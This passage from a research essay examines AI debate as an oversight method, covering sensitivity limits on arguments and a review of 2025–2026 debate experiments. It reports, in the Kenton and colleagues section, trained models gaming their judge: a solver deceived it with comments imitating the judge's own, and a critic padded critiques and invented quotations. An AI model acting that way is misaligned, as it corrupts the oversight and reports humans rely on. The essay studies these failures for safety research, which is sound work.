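Suppose that 99 sources are all reliable, but the opponent says there is a 5 per cent chance that they are all wrong and a 95 per cent chance that they are all right. He is off by five percentage points on each source and on whatever a majority of them supports, so taking the majority does not shrink the error. The new condition covers linked errors like these and allows an error to grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

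### Objecting that the argument is too delicate

In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and three other researchers published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which describes a simpler protocol that again lets the opponent choose which step to dispute. The opener splits his claim into sub-claims and says which are true. These answers must imply the claim he is defending under the rule agreed beforehand. The opponent can then pick a sub-claim for the next round, or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to errors in single sub-claims. A calculation shows whether the objection is justified, and if it is, the opener loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues until it reaches a question the judge can answer.

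Suppose the rule accepts a claim in social science if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The opener says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so he must be wrong about at least 17 of his 66. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of landing on one that the opener is wrong about.

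If the opener says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about a single one of them would overturn the result. An opponent who checked one of the 50 at random would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and would have to check all 50 to be sure.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | Chance that a random pick finds one | Sensitivity |
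| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. To calculate it, we list every group of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if the opener were wrong about all of them. We then give each sub-claim a weight, so that the weights in every such group add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights. When the opener claims 66 papers, it takes 17 errors among them to overturn the result, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

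The opponent also uses the weights to pick a sub-claim, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the opener must be wrong about at least one whole group, so the opponent picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight.

Sub-claims can have different weights. Suppose the conclusion holds only if a statistical assumption is true and most of the papers support it. The assumption could overturn the conclusion by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, while the 66 papers keep their weights of 1/17. The weights then total about 4.9. The opponent should question the assumption about one time in five and otherwise pick a paper at random. He then has about a one in five chance of finding an error, whichever part is false.

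Fractional block sensitivity equals ρ in the corrected stability condition, so this protocol and prover-estimator debate work for the same class of arguments. In prover-estimator debate, however, the opponent needs probabilities that the opener can't distinguish from the truth, while here he needs only the weights, which he can compute for a majority with one division.

If the rules keep the sensitivity no higher than ρ at each of *d* levels, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. A correct opener who keeps within the limit never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. About 190 debates would therefore expose a false answer 95 per cent of the time. Each debate takes one human judgement, whereas checking all the branches would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements if every claim has 99 sub-claims.

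This guarantee holds for each question separately, not only on average. It also holds however clever the opener is, even if he knows exactly where the error is, because he can't influence a random pick. Following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

### An objection to no particular step

An opponent who calls an argument too delicate means that one hidden error could overturn the conclusion and that nobody could be expected to find it. He does not refute anything the opener said, and he may even believe every sub-claim. The OpenAI rules already let a debater object to an argument's overall structure, but that objection is that the sub-claims would not establish the conclusion even if they were true, and here they would.

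If the judge accepted only direct refutations, she would have to ignore this complaint, and a dishonest opener could win by making his argument as delicate as possible. A workable rule has to limit the opponent to challenging single steps in most cases but still allow one kind of objection to the whole argument.

The new objection is much narrower than the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, which an opponent can make about any long argument. The limit on sensitivity is fixed before the debate, and anyone can calculate from the opener's answers whether his argument exceeds it, without deciding whether any of those answers is true. Both debaters therefore know in advance which openings the objection defeats, and an honest opener can choose an argument that stays within the limit. In this way the objection resembles a listed rebuttal in Glazer and Rubinstein's model.

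Scientists ask for something similar when they combine the results of many studies. They often repeat the analysis leaving out one study at a time, and they distrust a conclusion that depends on a single study.

### Correct arguments that lose

A delicate argument can still be correct. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest opener has to say so, and he loses under any limit below 50. Mathematical proofs are even more delicate. Each step is normally necessary, so a proof with 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating mathematics separately. Debaters could write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debate only the claims that need human judgement.

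For those claims, Chen and colleagues argue that the loss isn't too serious, because people make mistakes and an answer that changes when a few of their judgements change doesn't mean much anyway. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Taking the majority of several judgements protects against occasional slips by human judges, but it doesn't make a chain of necessary claims less fragile. Suppose the opener supports each of 20 necessary sub-claims with three separate judgements and takes the majority. Getting a sub-claim wrong now takes two wrong judgements, so each judgement has a weight of 1/2. With 60 judgements, the sensitivity of the whole argument rises from 20 to 30. The opener needs a different argument, in which the conclusion still holds if a whole sub-claim fails. Brown-Cohen and Irving recommend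 gathering many independent pieces of evidence, but they ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

No protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but can't be inspected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of *d* levels, and its branches end in different questions, any method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 answers, compared with about 190 for the protocol. This minimum applies even if an honest opponent helps the judge and both can see the entire argument.

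The count includes questions that the opponent answers himself by predicting what people would say. The count is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks very few questions but the opponent has to go through the whole argument.

A protocol would have to use something other than answers to questions to get below this minimum. Computer scientists have stronger methods for checking a calculation when they can read its code, but doing the same with human judgement is implausible, according to the paper. The guarantee relies only on the opponent's understanding of how the argument fits together, so the paper leaves open whether a protocol could make better use of his own knowledge.

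Barnes doubts that this line of work solves the problem she and Christiano described. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but said it should not change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell such arguments apart from honest ones that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol did this for their examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving concede in their post that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

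She wrote this in 2025, but it applies equally to the October 2026 protocol. If the opener says that RSA-2048 is prime and goes through the ranges one by one, every range matters and he loses for being too delicate. If he says that it isn't prime and gives a long proof that the fast test is reliable, every step matters and he loses for the same reason, although he is right. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes these cases. Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a step in the proof is sound, so they would know where to look if it contained an error, whereas nobody knows which range contains a factor.

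She also thinks that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her recipe might not work for most claims, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have won more often if they had relied on several independent lines of evidence. But some knowledge may have no short, stable argument behind it. She cites Christiano's example of an AI system that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated texts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for debate to work as a safety method. Irving, who works there, agreed with Barnes that the question needs experiments, and said that those since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

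## Experiments with free and restricted rebuttals

In most AI debate experiments of 2025 and 2026, the second speaker could reply with any argument that might win. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gave each debater a side and let it argue freely. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had to keep to 100 words a turn and a consistent line of argument, but they didn't have to answer any particular claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer for any reason.

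Other experiments restricted the reply, but seldom what it could address. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) limited only the length of a critique. The research group Arcadia Alignment told its critics to quote the code they were attacking or point to specific parts of an answer, but did not enforce this. Guan and Hou restricted the reply most, allowing their second speaker only to state how likely each sub-claim was to be true.

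### Two studies with human judges

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

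The October 2026 study had 507 participants in five conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. The experimenters balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
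| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology claims | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Consultancy did badly on the COVID-19 claims because judges tended to believe the consultant. We calculate from Rahman and colleagues' results for each situation that judges ended up right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, and about 37 per cent when it argued for the falsehood. In a debate, one debater always argues for the truth. Debate's ten-point advantage may therefore come from judges hearing both sides, whether or not the debaters answer each other.

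The result for science and technology is less certain than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at the start and 53 at the end. This improvement is statistically significant, but the group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The final nine-point gap between the debate and consultancy groups could easily be due to chance.

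The same study found mixed results when AI models were the judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, fell from 85.3 to 78.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that was not quite significant), and fell from 72.3 to 47.5 for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Most of these judges had much less room for improvement than the humans. When the experimenters instructed five of the larger models to hold a true or a false general belief, all five started between 50 and 54 per cent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o to 60.9, while the other three hardly changed. The contrast in the study's title between human and AI judges therefore depends partly on each group's starting accuracy.

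AI judges did at least as well as people on the COVID-19 claims. They were right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, and 78.5 per cent when Rahman and colleagues had them imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

### What a single critique adds

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. One model proposed an answer, a critic of the same kind assessed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They tried five pairs of debater and judge. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. (The score averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers.)

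In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge checked answers less often when it had a critic. The share of its correct verdicts that involved checking the answer fell from at least 67 per cent without a critic to at most 31 per cent with one.

Elasky and colleagues then removed the later speeches, leaving only the proposed answer and the first critique. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as before 94 to 99 per cent of the time. One opening and one rebuttal therefore gave almost all the benefit, at least with models that had no special training in debate.

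Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The solver was rewarded more when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic was rewarded more when the judge rejected it. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when it trained on the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to deceive the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's, and its accuracy then declined.

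The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Requiring the critic to quote the disputed passage would help little with such a judge unless somebody checked the quotations.

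Kenton and colleagues also tried making the solver write its solution in numbered steps, which lowered its accuracy. That version had no critic to dispute the steps, so we can learn little from it about disputed steps. Their main debates were also poorly suited to such disputes, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even if the critic finds an error in the reasoning, the answer may still be correct, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

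### Asking the critic to name the error

Arcadia Alignment's experiment shows why a specific objection can be so persuasive. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the group generated 50 solutions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate training with little compute, it then calculated how accurate the solutions would be if the solver and the critic each kept whichever of several attempts the judge scored highest.

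In programming, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the solver answer the critic improved accuracy further in programming and visual puzzles but reduced it in formal proofs. Picking the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference overall.

Critiques of programs worked best when they included a counterexample. In one example, the program has to calculate the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a network, and the proposed formula is wrong. One critic tested the formula on a centre with two branches, miscalculated the answer as 6, and found that the formula also gave 6. The judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 for the same case and said the formula's 6 was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

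The true answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. So the second critic was right to reject the formula, but its counterexample was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without working anything out, and the precise but mistaken number convinced it.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that naming an error helps a judge who does check. In the paper's method, a model looks for errors in a mathematical solution as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. For each suspected error, it must identify the claim or step and explain why the error might invalidate the solution. The model then decides separately whether each suspected error is real and serious. In the baseline, the same model judges the whole solution many times and takes a vote.

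The table shows how many invalid solutions each method filtered out on three sets of problems while rejecting at most 5 per cent of the valid ones. The model was gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem set | Voting on the whole solution | Checking specific errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100 | 38% | 70% |
| H2V | 69% | 85% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% | 58% |

On average, human experts would have had 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions to review, or 57 per cent fewer after the model that checks the errors was trained further. More computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since additional votes on the whole solution soon stopped helping. But the method also searches every part of the solution separately, which might matter more than having to name an error.

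Nie and colleagues also measured how well the model separates good cases from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single suspected errors. This suggests that the narrower question is easier, but the two scores cover different items, and some suspected errors were imaginary and may have been easy to dismiss. The experiment was also not a debate, because nobody defended the solution and the model that looked for errors was not rewarded for persuading anyone.

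*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used a stricter rule. An AI checker tried to write out every step of a proof in more detail and could call a step flawed only if it could show a specific false statement or invalid inference. On 21 research-level proofs, the step-by-step checker rejected all ten invalid ones, while a checker that read each proof as a whole caught eight. But the step-by-step checker also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. In one, it did not assume a property that specialists take for granted.

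Even without finding a flaw, the checker rejected a proof if some step remained unverified after repeated attempts. Sun's rule therefore puts the burden on the proof's author when nobody can settle a step, much as prover-estimator debate does. With so few proofs, it's hard to say whether catching two more invalid ones justifies the extra rejections of valid ones.

### Small models in prover-estimator debate

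Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to play the opener (prover) and the opponent (estimator). The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The opener defended an answer to each question. A stronger model, either GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, ruled on the last sub-claim.

Training lasted up to 100 rounds. In every round, the opponent learned from the correct answers to bring its probabilities closer to the truth. Every fifth round, the opener trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates between two untrained copies on 300 held-out questions.

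Neither side learned much. The opponent's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The opener's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. Guan and Hou describe the agents as settling into strategies that exploit the opponent's weaknesses or convey no information. Their measurements fit the second description better, since the opener changed too little to have learned to exploit the opponent.

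"Restricting Rebuttals to Arguments Related to the Opening Claim" also tested models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, without clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the opponent gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou also describe a conventional debate in which a challenger picks one sub-claim to attack, but they report no results for it. Those results would have allowed a direct comparison between two rules for the second speaker. Guan and Hou don't report how often the debates led to the right answer to the original question either.

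We can infer little about stronger models from these results. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but a model that can't divide a question into relevant parts never reaches the situation the theory describes. The opener was also trained very briefly, for at most 20 updates in the main experiment. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds, so Guan and Hou could not easily continue. Kenton and colleagues' much stronger model did learn from debate, though with free critiques and a different reward system.

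The experiment shows that correct incentives are not enough if the models can't learn from them. It did not test obfuscated arguments, because the debates were too shallow and Guan and Hou did not plant any hidden errors. They propose training the opponent separately first and restricting sub-claims to a few fixed forms, such as quoting evidence from the passage. Comparing these fixed forms with free-form sub-claims would be useful, but it would test a restriction on the opener, not on the rebuttal.

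### A test of the restriction itself

None of these experiments changes only what a rebuttal may be, so none can tell us whether the restriction helps. A test that did would start with a stored set of solutions to questions with known answers, half of them right and half wrong. Every rule would then face exactly the same openings. The same model would write the rebuttals, with the same word limit and the same amount of computation, and the same judges would decide whether each solution was correct. Only the instructions for the rebuttal would differ:

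- **Free:** the critic may give any reason to reject the solution.
- **Same-subject:** the critic must quote one step and discuss it, but need not show that it is false.
- **Direct refutation:** the critic must quote one step and explain why it is false.

A program would check that each quotation is genuine. The critic should also be able to concede under every rule, since half the solutions contain no error.

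The same debater must also speak last in both the free and restricted versions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 questions of opinion and found that the second debater had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns. If only the restricted version gave the solver an extra reply, the difference in accuracy might come from that reply rather than from the restriction.

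Half the judges should know the rule, and the other half should read the same rebuttals without knowing it. If the rule helps only because it produces clearer rebuttals, both groups should benefit equally. If judges also draw conclusions from what the critic did not say, as the listener does in the five-aspect model, those who know the rule should do better.

Some of the wrong solutions should contain errors that the critic can't find, even though it knows the answer is wrong. Direct refutation will probably do worst on these, and the experimenters should report the results for them separately. Otherwise the average would depend mainly on how many such solutions they included.

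Listed rebuttals need their own experiment, because an ordinary solution doesn't come with a table of acceptable replies. Experimenters could run the five-aspect debate with real debaters and compare the optimal table with a rule that accepts every reply. Unlike the student questionnaires, this would measure how often the right side wins and whether debaters can find the winning openings.

A test of free and restricted critiques would need about 1,250 independent judgements for each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. Groups of 92, as in the October 2026 study, would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. A test of the larger size would be affordable with AI judges. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on more than 52,000 calls to Claude, but nearly all of those were for the solver's replies to the critic.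 Generating just 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each takes 2,550 calls, or roughly $25 per question at the same price per call.

The experimenters should then repeat the comparison after training a critic under each rule. Even if an untrained critic follows an instruction to quote one step and explain the error honestly, it may learn in training to pick whichever true step looks most suspicious to the judge.
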